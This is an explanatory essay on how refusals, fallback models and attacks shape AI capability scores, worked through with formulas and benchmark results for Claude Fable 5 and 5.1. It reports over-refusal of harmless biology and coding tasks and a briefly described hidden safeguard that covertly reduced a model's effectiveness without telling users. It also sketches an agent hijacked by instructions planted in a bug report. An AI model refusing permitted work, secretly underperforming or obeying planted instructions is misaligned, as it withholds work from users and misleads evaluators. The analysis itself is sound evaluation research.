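# Capability and adversarial robustness in AI evaluations: when refusals and jailbreaks should count against a score

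## What a capability score measures, and how refusals and attacks enter it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does on a set of tasks. A capability score sums up the result, usually as the percentage of tasks completed correctly. Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that different people can test different models and compare the results. Developers publish scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Whether a system completes a task depends on its skill, on the safeguards that developers build in to stop harmful use, and on whether anyone is attacking the system, though most readers take the score as a measure of skill.

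Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools over many steps, has to read customers' bug reports, find the security flaw they point to, and write a patch. An automated grader then runs tests on the code. On Monday the agent misunderstands the code and writes a patch that doesn't work. On Tuesday a filter around the model mistakes the analysis of the flaw for preparation of an attack and stops the work. On Wednesday an outsider has planted instructions in one of the bug reports, and the agent follows them instead of finishing the patch. The tests fail each day, and the grader records a zero each time.

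Monday's zero is evidence about the agent's skill, but Tuesday's and Wednesday's could each have come from an agent that would otherwise have written a perfect patch. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes of failure, including unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer. It treats a single failed item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

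### The terms

*Capability* here means what a system can do when it is trying to do the task. *Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full capability in a test. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits harmful use. Developers train models to decline certain requests (refusal training), screen inputs and outputs with separate programs (classifiers), and restrict who gets access. A *refusal* is a task declined on safety grounds, whether by the model or by a classifier. Some products have a *fallback*, which passes the refused request to another model, usually a weaker one, to answer instead. For testing, developers may also keep a *helpful-only model*, a version without the refusal training.

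*Abstention* is declining to answer because one does not know the answer, and it is different from refusal. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* separates both from deferral, where a system stops because the decision belongs to a human official. A grader that records all three as "no answer" loses the reason the system stopped. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless request, tends to accompany the refusals that developers want. The same essay reports that in OR-Bench, a test of 25 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless but sensitive-sounding ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878 (1 would mean identical rankings). The prompts were synthetic and the models have since changed, so the exact figure may not hold for current systems.

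A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *prompt injection* consists of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, which divert it from its user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually a victim in a prompt injection. A jailbreak can raise task completion, because the model does things it would otherwise have declined, while a prompt injection can lower it, because the agent may leave undone what it would otherwise have finished.

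*Adversarial robustness* is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it fail. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because an attack with a 5% chance of working on a single try would have about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten tries, if the tries were independent.

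### The model and the system around it

A filter caused Tuesday's failure, and the model may have had nothing to do with it. The model is the trained network. Customers use a larger system that also includes standing instructions from the developer or operator, classifiers, tools, searchable documents and perhaps a fallback. An evaluator who tests through the ordinary commercial interface is testing this whole system, even if the results table names only the model.

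The US standards institute, NIST, tests "applications" in its ARIA evaluations, and defines an application as a system based on generative AI to which it has programming access (NIST, 2025). The distinction between such a system and the network inside it matters because the same network can behave differently under different instructions. According to *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, OR-Bench found that adding safety instructions to the system prompt made models reject more toxic prompts but also more harmless ones, by amounts that differed from model to model. Any benchmark containing such prompts could therefore have given the same network a different score.

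### Why refusals lower the score and vulnerability does not

Suppose a system solves a share *p* of the tasks it attempts and refuses a share *r* of all tasks. If the grader marks a refusal as a failure, which is what happens when nobody thinks about it, the score is

*S* = *p*(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, the system scores 81%. An evaluator who excluded the refused tasks would report 90%.

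Now put an attacker into the test. Let planted instructions appear in a share *q* of the tasks, let them succeed at a rate *a*, and assume that a hijacked agent leaves its user's task unfinished and that attacks and refusals fall on tasks independently. Then

*S* = *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *qa*).

An ordinary benchmark contains no attacks, so *q* is zero and *a* drops out of the formula. The score is 81% whether attacks on the system would succeed 1% of the time or 90%. If half the tasks carried an attack that worked 40% of the time, the score would fall to about 65%.

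A capability score includes refusals unless the evaluator removes them, and the refusal rate depends on the system and the choice of tasks. The evaluator decides whether to include attacks and how often they occur. Even when attacks are included, the score can miss the damage, because an agent may finish its user's patch and also carry out an attacker's planted instruction. The tests then pass, and the grader records a success.

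Official guidance has the same asymmetry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that evaluators who want a capability test to show the upper bound of what a model can do may need to adjust the prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, and should document each change. It excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses by attack. That is a sensible limit on the guide's scope, but it means an evaluator can follow the guide fully and produce a score that contains no information about attacks.

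Robustness results mostly come from a separate set of tests. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and contrasted them with older benchmarks, which developed around maximising capability. The two kinds can rank models in opposite orders. For example, GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, but a safety test may judge it worse because it can produce harmful material that GPT-2 cannot. The review also found that 79% of the safety benchmarks use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, which hides how severe each failure was. A reader looking for the missing *a* will therefore often find a number measured on other tasks under other conditions.

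Evaluators can collect both kinds of result on the same tasks. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of multimodal models, defines three measures for a task that depends on earlier steps: performance with no help, performance when the evaluator supplies correct results for those steps, and performance when the evaluator supplies false ones. The false results are mistaken information rather than an attack, so this only resembles robustness testing. But the study can report performance under corruption separately because the evaluator deliberately introduced the false results.

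### What it means to say that a model can do something

Whether the refused task should count as a failure depends on what "can" means. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that comparisons of people and machines need this distinction, and took his model from the study of infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so the dropping may reflect poor motor control. Allowing for such constraints does not always reveal hidden competence. Because a chimpanzee's vocal tract is unsuited to English, researchers taught one sign language, but he still failed to master its grammar.

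The conditional analysis of model abilities, a philosophical account, turns this into something an evaluator could apply. It starts from an old idea about people, that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. On this account, a model can do a task if there are background conditions (a prompt, settings, tools) under which its output reliably succeeds, across many instances of the task, when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task.

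"Trying" here implies no will or feeling. A model counts as trying if its output changes when something that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. If a model that answers 65 to 48 + 17 is adding, it should give a different answer to 49 + 17 and the same answer to "the sum of 48 and 17". A model instructed to answer 65 to everything would get the original question right but fail this test, so its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add. The requirement that the model be trying is meant to exclude lucky and memorised answers as well as to excuse failures. An evaluator following this account runs many instances under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures how reliably the rest succeed.

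A refusal is not an attempt at the task, so, like other non-attempts, it counts neither for nor against the capability. On this view, refusal training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how well it does them when it tries. That fits with the observations that a small amount of further training can undo refusal training and that jailbreaks can get round it. A filter works in the same way from outside the model. If it were perfect, the deployed system would be unable to produce the harmful output, but the model inside it would still have that ability.

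The account is hard to apply. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is no irrelevant change to test. Outputs alone can't settle which explanation of them is best, so an evaluator may have to look inside the model. If a model refuses nearly everything, its few attempts are weak evidence. If refusal training worked so well that nothing could ever get the model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability.

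A hijacked agent is harder to classify than a refusal. Wednesday's agent did what the planted text told it to do. Its output would probably have stayed the same if the flawed code had been different, but would have changed with the planted text. By the behavioural test, then, it did not attempt the patch, and its result should be excluded along with the refusals. But the agent had taken on the job before the attack diverted it. Whether its vulnerability counts as a missing ability depends partly on how the evaluator described the task. If the task was to write a patch, the attack merely interrupted a skill. If it was to write a patch from bug reports that strangers can send in, staying on task while reading them is arguably part of the skill, and the agent failed at it.

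That is a question of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when validity is low. A low score may be too, for example if the evaluator reads Tuesday's zero as a lack of programming skill.

### What people use the score for

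The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to first decide why they are testing, because the purpose affects which benchmarks they pick and how they score the results. Four purposes matter here. Buyers use scores to choose a product, often from several with similar prices and claims. Researchers and forecasters use them to track progress across generations of models. Governments and developers use them to judge dangerous capability, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and their customers use them to decide whether to release or deploy a system, which tools to give it, and whose data it can access.

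## How to score a task the model refuses

When a model refuses some of the tasks in a test, the evaluator has to decide how to score those tasks. Evaluators usually count each refused task as a failure, drop it from the test, let a fallback model do it and count that model's answer, or report the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers would allow. These rules can give results more than 30 percentage points apart on the same run.

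Let *r* again be the share of tasks refused and *p* the share of attempted tasks solved. Let *u* be the share of the refused tasks that the model would have solved if it had tried them. Its capability on the whole test is then

*C* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *ru*.

A test run measures *r* and *p* but not *u*. In choosing a scoring rule, the evaluator therefore either makes an assumption about *u* or decides that *u* doesn't matter for the evaluation's purpose.

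### What each rule assumes

Counting refusals as failures gives (1 − *r*)*p*, the formula from the previous section. This *strict score* sets *u* to zero, so it understates the model's skill whenever the model could have done any of the refused tasks. It can still be the right measure of service. If a company sends its work to a model and has no fallback, refused tasks go undone, and the company wants to know what share of its work will be finished. The strict score also suits evaluators who want no other model's work mixed into the result.

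Dropping the refused tasks gives *p*, which measures how well the model does on the tasks it agrees to do. Researchers comparing skill across models have reason to prefer this score. However, it equals the model's capability on the whole test only if *u* equals *p*, meaning that the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others. This is often doubtful, because classifiers pick tasks out by subject. The leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, once had an "exclude refusal" view that similarly left out contests where a model had declined to answer.

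The software company Tessl excluded refusals when it compared two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the cheaper Claude Opus 4.8, on everyday agent tasks. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. On the other 917, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl warned that this near-tie covers only the tasks Fable 5 agreed to do. Excluding the refusals probably changed which model came first. If the 26 refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks would be 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it averaged at least 32 points on those 26.

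If a fallback model answers the refused tasks, the score is (1 − *r*)*p* + *rf*, where *f* is the share of those tasks it solves. This *blended score* measures how well the product does with the fallback switched on, which is what a buyer who will use it that way needs to know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued for it by saying that "the benchmark is the benchmark". He reasoned that if the product hands a question to a weaker model, that model's answer should count because it is what the user gets. He accepted that the score then doesn't describe the less restricted version of the same model. The argument is sound for a product with automatic fallback, but a developer can sell one model both with and without a fallback, in which case only some users get the weaker model's answers.

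The blended score is also a lower bound on the model's capability if the model would have done at least as well on the refused tasks as its fallback did (*u* ≥ *f*). This assumption is usually plausible when the fallback is a weaker model from the same developer.

If a model refuses a fraction *r* of tasks and succeeds on a fraction *p* of the rest, an evaluator who wants to assume nothing about *u*, the fraction of refused tasks it could have done, can let *u* take any value from 0 to 1. The model's capability then lies between (1 − *r*)*p* and (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*. These bounds suit people for whom a wrong guess would have serious consequences, such as officials who judge whether a model could help with an attack and need to know how high its skill might be. The bounds are *r* apart, so they are tight when refusals are rare and become nearly useless as refusals increase.

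### The rules applied to Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The benchmarking company Vals AI found that the model often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so it ran the model with two fallbacks, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail on two benchmarks to calculate all four results.

On SRE Bench, a fallback assisted with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with those tasks marked normally and 10.69% (28 solved) with all of them marked as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (41.8%), and the runs that involved a fallback solved 32 of the other 195 (16.4%). If Fable 5.1 could have solved all 195 by itself, it would have scored 85.1%.

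Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. A fallback assisted with only 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% when the results of those 23 were counted and 79.03% when all of them were marked as failures, so 211 of the 244 unassisted tasks and 16 of the 23 assisted ones were solved.

| Rule | Formula | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
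| Count as failure | (1 − *r*)*p* | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Use the fallback | (1 − *r*)*p* + *rf* | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Drop | *p* | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Bounds | (1 − *r*)*p* to (1 − *r*)*p* + *r* | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the choice of rule matters little unless someone is comparing models that score within a few points of each other. The strict score is six points below the blended one, and the blended and dropped scores nearly agree. On SRE Bench, the four results support quite different descriptions of the model. A reader who saw only the 10.7% would think the model could barely do this work, but it solved two in five of the tasks it did alone.

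The true figure may not be 41.8%, which is based on only 67 tasks and has a standard error of about 6 points. The success rate on the 195 assisted tasks may be low because the fallback models are weaker, the tasks are harder, or changing models partway through a task hurts performance. Vals AI's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An evaluator could learn more by giving all 262 tasks to another model that refuses none of them. If that model also did much worse on the 195 than on the 67, it would suggest that the refused tasks are harder and that dropping them would inflate Fable 5.1's score.

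The error bars published with scores don't account for the choice of scoring rule. Vals AI reports 22.90% with a standard error of 2.60 points, which describes how much the score might vary if the benchmark contained other, similar tasks. Vals AI's *Methodology* states that such error bars leave out variation between deployment settings. Switching from the blended to the strict rule changes the SRE Bench score by 12.2 points, nearly five times the reported standard error.

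### How evaluators scored Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Evaluators first had to deal with this on a large scale when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 adds safeguards to the model underlying Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not offer to the public. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged prompt went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, which programmers and most evaluators use, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either switch on a fallback or record a failure.

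Two people using Fable 5 on the same day could therefore have had systems with different scores. Anthropic's applications used the blended system by default, while a programmer who hadn't set up a fallback got the strict one.

The automatic switch also made evaluation harder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the change of model in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

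The programmer Simon Willison reported an outcry over a hidden safeguard described in Fable 5's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. If a request was aimed at developing frontier language models, the system would limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. None of the four rules can handle a hidden safeguard, because the grader sees only an ordinary attempt of poor quality. The refusal rate therefore appears to be zero, and the safeguard lowers *p* as if the model lacked skill.

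#### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It reported a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten benchmarks, and ranked Fable 5 first (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The fallback was used on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures can both be right, since a benchmark full of graduate-level science triggers a biology classifier more often than ordinary use does.

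On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks, Fable 5 scored 53% and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 by itself came second with just under 46%. If it did about as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it supplied about 4 of Fable 5's 53 points. Without those points, Fable 5's strict score would be about 49%. Fable 5 would lose first place only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than about three quarters of the refused questions correctly, so it probably ranks first under either rule.

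#### Vals AI

Vals AI ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback because the API often refused. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), this mainly affected four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Vals AI also published strict scores and saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

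On Vals AI's overall index, the choice of rule made almost no difference: the score was 75.14% blended and 74.92% strict. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the same article gives a blended score of 93.18%, which ranked second, and a strict score of 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

The two GPQA scores give a rough estimate of how many questions Fable 5 refused. The gap between them, 37.6% of the test, consists of refused questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least that many. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. Dropping the refused questions would give a score between 89% and 100%, so the strict score that put Fable 5 in 94th place reflects the classifier much more than the model's knowledge of science.

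For a chemist who planned to use Fable 5 through the API without a fallback, 55.56% was still the relevant number. It was also a better warning about refusals than the overall index, which could have led the chemist to think they hardly mattered.

#### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks, such as building a financial model or analysing brain scans. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and separated the tasks it did alone from those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate for the Fable 5 run was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so counting the diverted tasks widened its lead over Fable 5 from one point to two.

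The article also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If 35% of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies only about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The 35% may refer to a different set of tasks or count refusals differently.

The benchmark's own results don't settle it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, which holds the archived leaderboard for the first version, now lists Fable 5 at 25.7%, behind Opus 4.8 at 27.0% and GPT-5.5 at 26.6%. It gives no separate figures for diverted tasks. According to a footnote, the variant Anthropic served may not have been the full model, rerunning the test doesn't guarantee getting it, and the scores may understate the model's ability. The 35% is best left out of any calculation.

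Fable 5 is slightly below its own fallback in the archived ranking. The gap is about two tasks, so it could easily be chance. But a blended score will tend to be close to the fallback's score when the fallback handles many of the tasks.

#### ProgramBench and ARC Prize

ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, is the extreme case. A chart in The Batch put Fable 5's fallback rate there at 100%, and Mowshowitz likewise reported that Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. With *r* equal to 1, the strict score is zero. Dropping the refused tasks leaves nothing to score, and the bounds run from 0 to 100%. Only the blended score looks normal, and it comes entirely from Opus 4.8, which by Mowshowitz's account scored between 79% and 88% on ProgramBench. Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model as Fable 5, scored between 84% and 93%. The blended score would have come fairly close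 to the model's real skill, but only because the fallback was nearly as good.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize keeps one set of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Because the evaluator declined to run the tests, there are no responses for a scoring rule to apply to. Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary arrangement without data retention for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The arrangement covers customers' own internal business applications, and it isn't clear that a public benchmark qualifies.

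#### The July release

Mowshowitz recounted that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a jailbreak. When the model returned in July with added safeguards, the company Mercor retested it on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. The score on observability tasks, which involve finding faults from a running system's logs and measurements, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on integration tasks fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%, and the score on APEX-Agents, another Mercor benchmark, only from 43.6% to 43.3%.

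Mercor attributed the lost points to the added safeguards but also said the new version seemed to struggle with diagnosis. These are different explanations, and an evaluator needs refusal counts for both versions to choose between them. A score for a model with safeguards also reflects the safeguards in place at the time of the test. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time and says it is working to reduce their false positives, so the same model could gain points later without becoming any better at the tasks.

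### How testing software records a refusal

Many evaluators never consciously choose a rule and get their software's default. In Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the default is the strict rule. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal by one of Anthropic's classifiers arrives as a normal response with a marker showing that a content filter stopped it. Unless the evaluator has changed the settings, the agent then stops and Inspect passes the task on for scoring. The task typically scores zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure".

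The evaluator can change this in three ways:

- Setting `fail_on_refusal` turns each refusal into an error that names the model and the policy area. By itself this stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal, so an evaluator who wants to finish the run must also tell Inspect to continue after errors. The refused tasks are then easy to find, and the evaluator can drop them, count them as failures or calculate bounds.
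- Setting `retry_refusals` makes the agent ask again. If a classifier sometimes lets a request through on a second try, the measured refusal rate will depend on how many tries the evaluator allows. One of Inspect's two standard agents makes three retries by default and the other makes none.
- Setting `fallback_models` names up to three models to try in order, which produces a blended score. Inspect records which model produced each response and how many times a fallback stepped in during each task, and its results viewer marks the affected tasks.

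The fallback setting works only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores it and gives a warning when the evaluator reaches the same model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or sends requests in batches. As a result, two evaluators could run the same script on the same model, and one could get a blended score while the other gets a strict score.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing". Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An agent may send dozens of requests during one task, so the fallback can end up doing almost the entire task or only the last few steps, depending on when the flag occurs. The 195 SRE Bench tasks that Vals AI calls "fallback-assisted" could include both cases. Marking all of them as failures may deny Fable 5.1 credit for work it mostly did, and marking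 them normally may give it credit for work it hardly touched. To be exact, an evaluator would report the share of steps each model took.

If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. A blended score can then drop towards the strict one because the evaluator ran too many tasks at once.

A refusal may also have little to do with the danger of the task. Anthropic's API sorts refusals into categories, which include cybersecurity, biology and a general category for other harms. Another category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms, and another covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. Older benchmark prompts often ask for this reasoning before the answer, for instance in a scratchpad section, so even a harmless arithmetic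 question could draw a refusal. For this category, Anthropic advises customers to change the prompt and recommends no fallback. An evaluator who counted these refusals as failures would be scoring the wording of the benchmark. The API response includes the category, so the evaluator can check it before choosing a scoring rule.

### What evaluators do now

By November 2026 blended scores had become common, but the main evaluators had not put a general rule for them in the obvious places. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for version 5.0.1 of its index, says in its general testing parameters that the company retries failed requests up to 30 times and reviews by hand any question that still fails. The strict rule applies to the refusals that remain, so a question blocked by every available API for a proprietary model may lower the score, though the company considers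 the effect immaterial. The parameters contain no rule on fallbacks, but in practice the company has labelled blended results. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that the company's summer comparison of leading models included an entry marked "max reasoning with fallback".

Vals AI's methodology has no rule on refusals or fallbacks either, and the company explains its choice in the notes on each model's release. The methodology distinguishes between testing models, agents and finished products, and Vals AI says it calls models through a fixed setup so that differences in scores reflect the model. A blended score is closer to a product test than a model test, since two or three models produced it. The results list for Fable 5.1 also seems to mix blended and strict scores. It shows the blended scores for SRE Bench and Legal Research Bench, but the strict score of 5.83% for a legal benchmark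 made by the company Harvey, where the blended score was 6.67%.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the new version of the benchmark, has 122 public tasks. It defines a pass rate that counts only fully completed tasks and a second score that gives partial credit. Its methodology has no rule for refused or diverted tasks, and its leaderboard has no column for them.

Evaluators could fix most of this without agreeing on a rule by publishing the number of tasks, the number that involved a refusal, and both the strict and the blended score. Readers could then calculate the other results themselves. Vals AI published these figures for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench. For Legal Research Bench, it gave the blended score (55.29%) and the strict score (54.33%) but not the number of assisted tasks, so readers can tell that the fallbacks added about one point but not how often Fable 5.1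 refused.

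## How refusals distort comparisons between models

Publishing both a strict score and a blended score shows how much refusals lower one model's score, but not which of two models is more skilled, because the tasks a model refuses are rarely typical of the test. Classifiers flag tasks by subject, and a subject such as virology or software security may contain many of the test's harder tasks.

Long tasks are also more likely to be interrupted by a classifier than short ones. Suppose a classifier has a 2% chance of stopping an agent at each step, independently of the other steps. The agent would get through a five-step task without being stopped about 90% of the time, but a fifty-step task only 36% of the time. Since long tasks tend to be harder, even a classifier whose stops were unrelated to subject matter would stop hard tasks more often than easy ones.

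### A worked example

Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and Model A would solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60 of the 100. A classifier then blocks 80% of the hard tasks, which leaves ten. Model A solves 45 easy tasks and three of the ten remaining hard ones. Dropping the refusals raises its score from 60% to 80% (48 of 60), while counting them as failures lowers it to 48%.

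Model B has no classifier. It solves 92% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so it scores 66%. Model B is better at both kinds of task, but dropping refusals reverses the ranking and puts Model A ahead by 14 points. Counting refusals as failures ranks the models correctly but makes Model A look much weaker than it is, because Model B then leads by 18 points, three times its true lead.

### When an evaluator can ignore missing answers

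In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, all of which the example can illustrate.

If a computer crash had wiped 40 of Model A's 100 results at random, the other 60 would be a fair sample, and Model A would score about 60% on them. Statisticians call data lost this way *missing completely at random*.

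Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on information the analyst has recorded. The classifier in the example blocks hard tasks more often than easy ones, but among the hard tasks, blocking does not depend on whether Model A could solve them. An analyst who knows which tasks are hard can therefore correct the score. Model A solved 90% of the easy tasks it attempted and 30% of the hard ones. Each kind makes up half the test, so the corrected score is 60%.

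Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded information. Suppose the classifier mostly blocks the most complicated hard tasks. The ten hard tasks that remain are easier than the 40 it blocked, and Model A solves six of them. The same repair now gives 75%, though Model A's capability is still 60%. The analyst can't detect the error from the results without knowing how Model A would have done on the blocked tasks.

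Educational testing has a similar problem with students who skip questions. Steffi Pohl and colleagues, among others, have studied statistical models that estimate a student's tendency to omit questions alongside the student's ability. The parallel with refusals is loose because students often skip a question when they don't know the answer, which is closer to abstention in AI evaluations. A classifier flags a question because of its subject, even though the model might have been able to answer it easily.

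### Which tasks go missing

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks in 10,552 runs. The model refused every long task and nearly all the tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics. It answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark, TxBench-PP. It almost always refused work on pathogens, and refused some analyses with less obvious risks, such as how variants in a human genome affect a person's response to a drug. It never refused a task about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write routine code for processing data.

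A score that left out the refusals would therefore mostly measure how well Fable 5.1 handles mouse data and routine code. It would also be based on few tasks. Even if the model had solved all seven TxBench-PP tasks it answered, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 59% to 100%.

LatchBio found it hard to quantify the difference between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 because the sample had shrunk and the attempted problems differed in difficulty. It described individual tasks instead. In one, both models noticed that a comparison between laboratory plates was skewed because matching positions often held the same compound, but only Fable 5.1 removed those pairs. This is decent evidence that Fable 5.1 can reason more carefully than Opus 5 on some problems. But LatchBio picked the tasks as examples of improvement, so they can't show how often Fable 5.1 does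 better.

The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the program that runs a model as an agent. Fable 5.1 refused more often in the Pi harness than in Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tried. On SpatialBench-Verified, for example, it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. On those benchmarks, an evaluator who moved both models from Pi to Claude Code would have reduced Fable 5.1's refusals and increased Opus 5's.

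Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had already produced about 1,900 tokens (fragments of words) and run four commands. This makes it harder to assume that the answers are missing at random, because the model's actions partly determine whether the classifier stops it. A classifier might stop an agent that quickly reaches the sensitive part of an analysis, but not a less capable one that never gets there. If this happens often, refusals remove some of the runs that were going best, but LatchBio's results don't show whether it does.

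Models can refuse the same prompts at very different rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. AI judges classified the answers. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. On the harmless proteins alone, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while 13 of the 19 models stayed below 7%.

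A model's refusal rate limits its strict score, although RefusalBench doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. A model that was perfect at protein design but refused as often as Opus 4.7 could score at most 23.4% on the harmless prompts.

The models also refused different kinds of work. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of prompts that asked for a data-analysis script and 57% of those that asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. Three of the four Claude models refused 47–48% of script prompts but 70–100% of design prompts. If an evaluator excluded each model's refusals from its score, GPT-5.5's score would include almost no scripting, while scripting would be over-represented in the scores of those three Claude models. Weidener and colleagues draw a sharper contrast between the Claude models and DeepSeek R1, but R1 refused only about two of some 700 prompts, so there is little evidence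 for that comparison.

Refusals also distort comparisons over time. Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the time on the harmless proteins, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every prompt in the most dangerous group. The newer model refused 23 prompts that the older one had mostly answered, and no prompt changed in the opposite direction. A forecaster who tracked strict scores on tasks like these could see a steep fall between the two versions even if Opus 4.7 were better at biology. The cause may lie outside the model. Nearly all the Claude refusals had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter in Anthropic's service.

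### One model tested before and after a change in safeguards

Mercor's July retest of Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case, because the company ran the same benchmark on what was nominally the same model. The observability score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* identifies a new cybersecurity classifier as the biggest change. The classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before and sends the blocked ones to Claude Opus 4.8.

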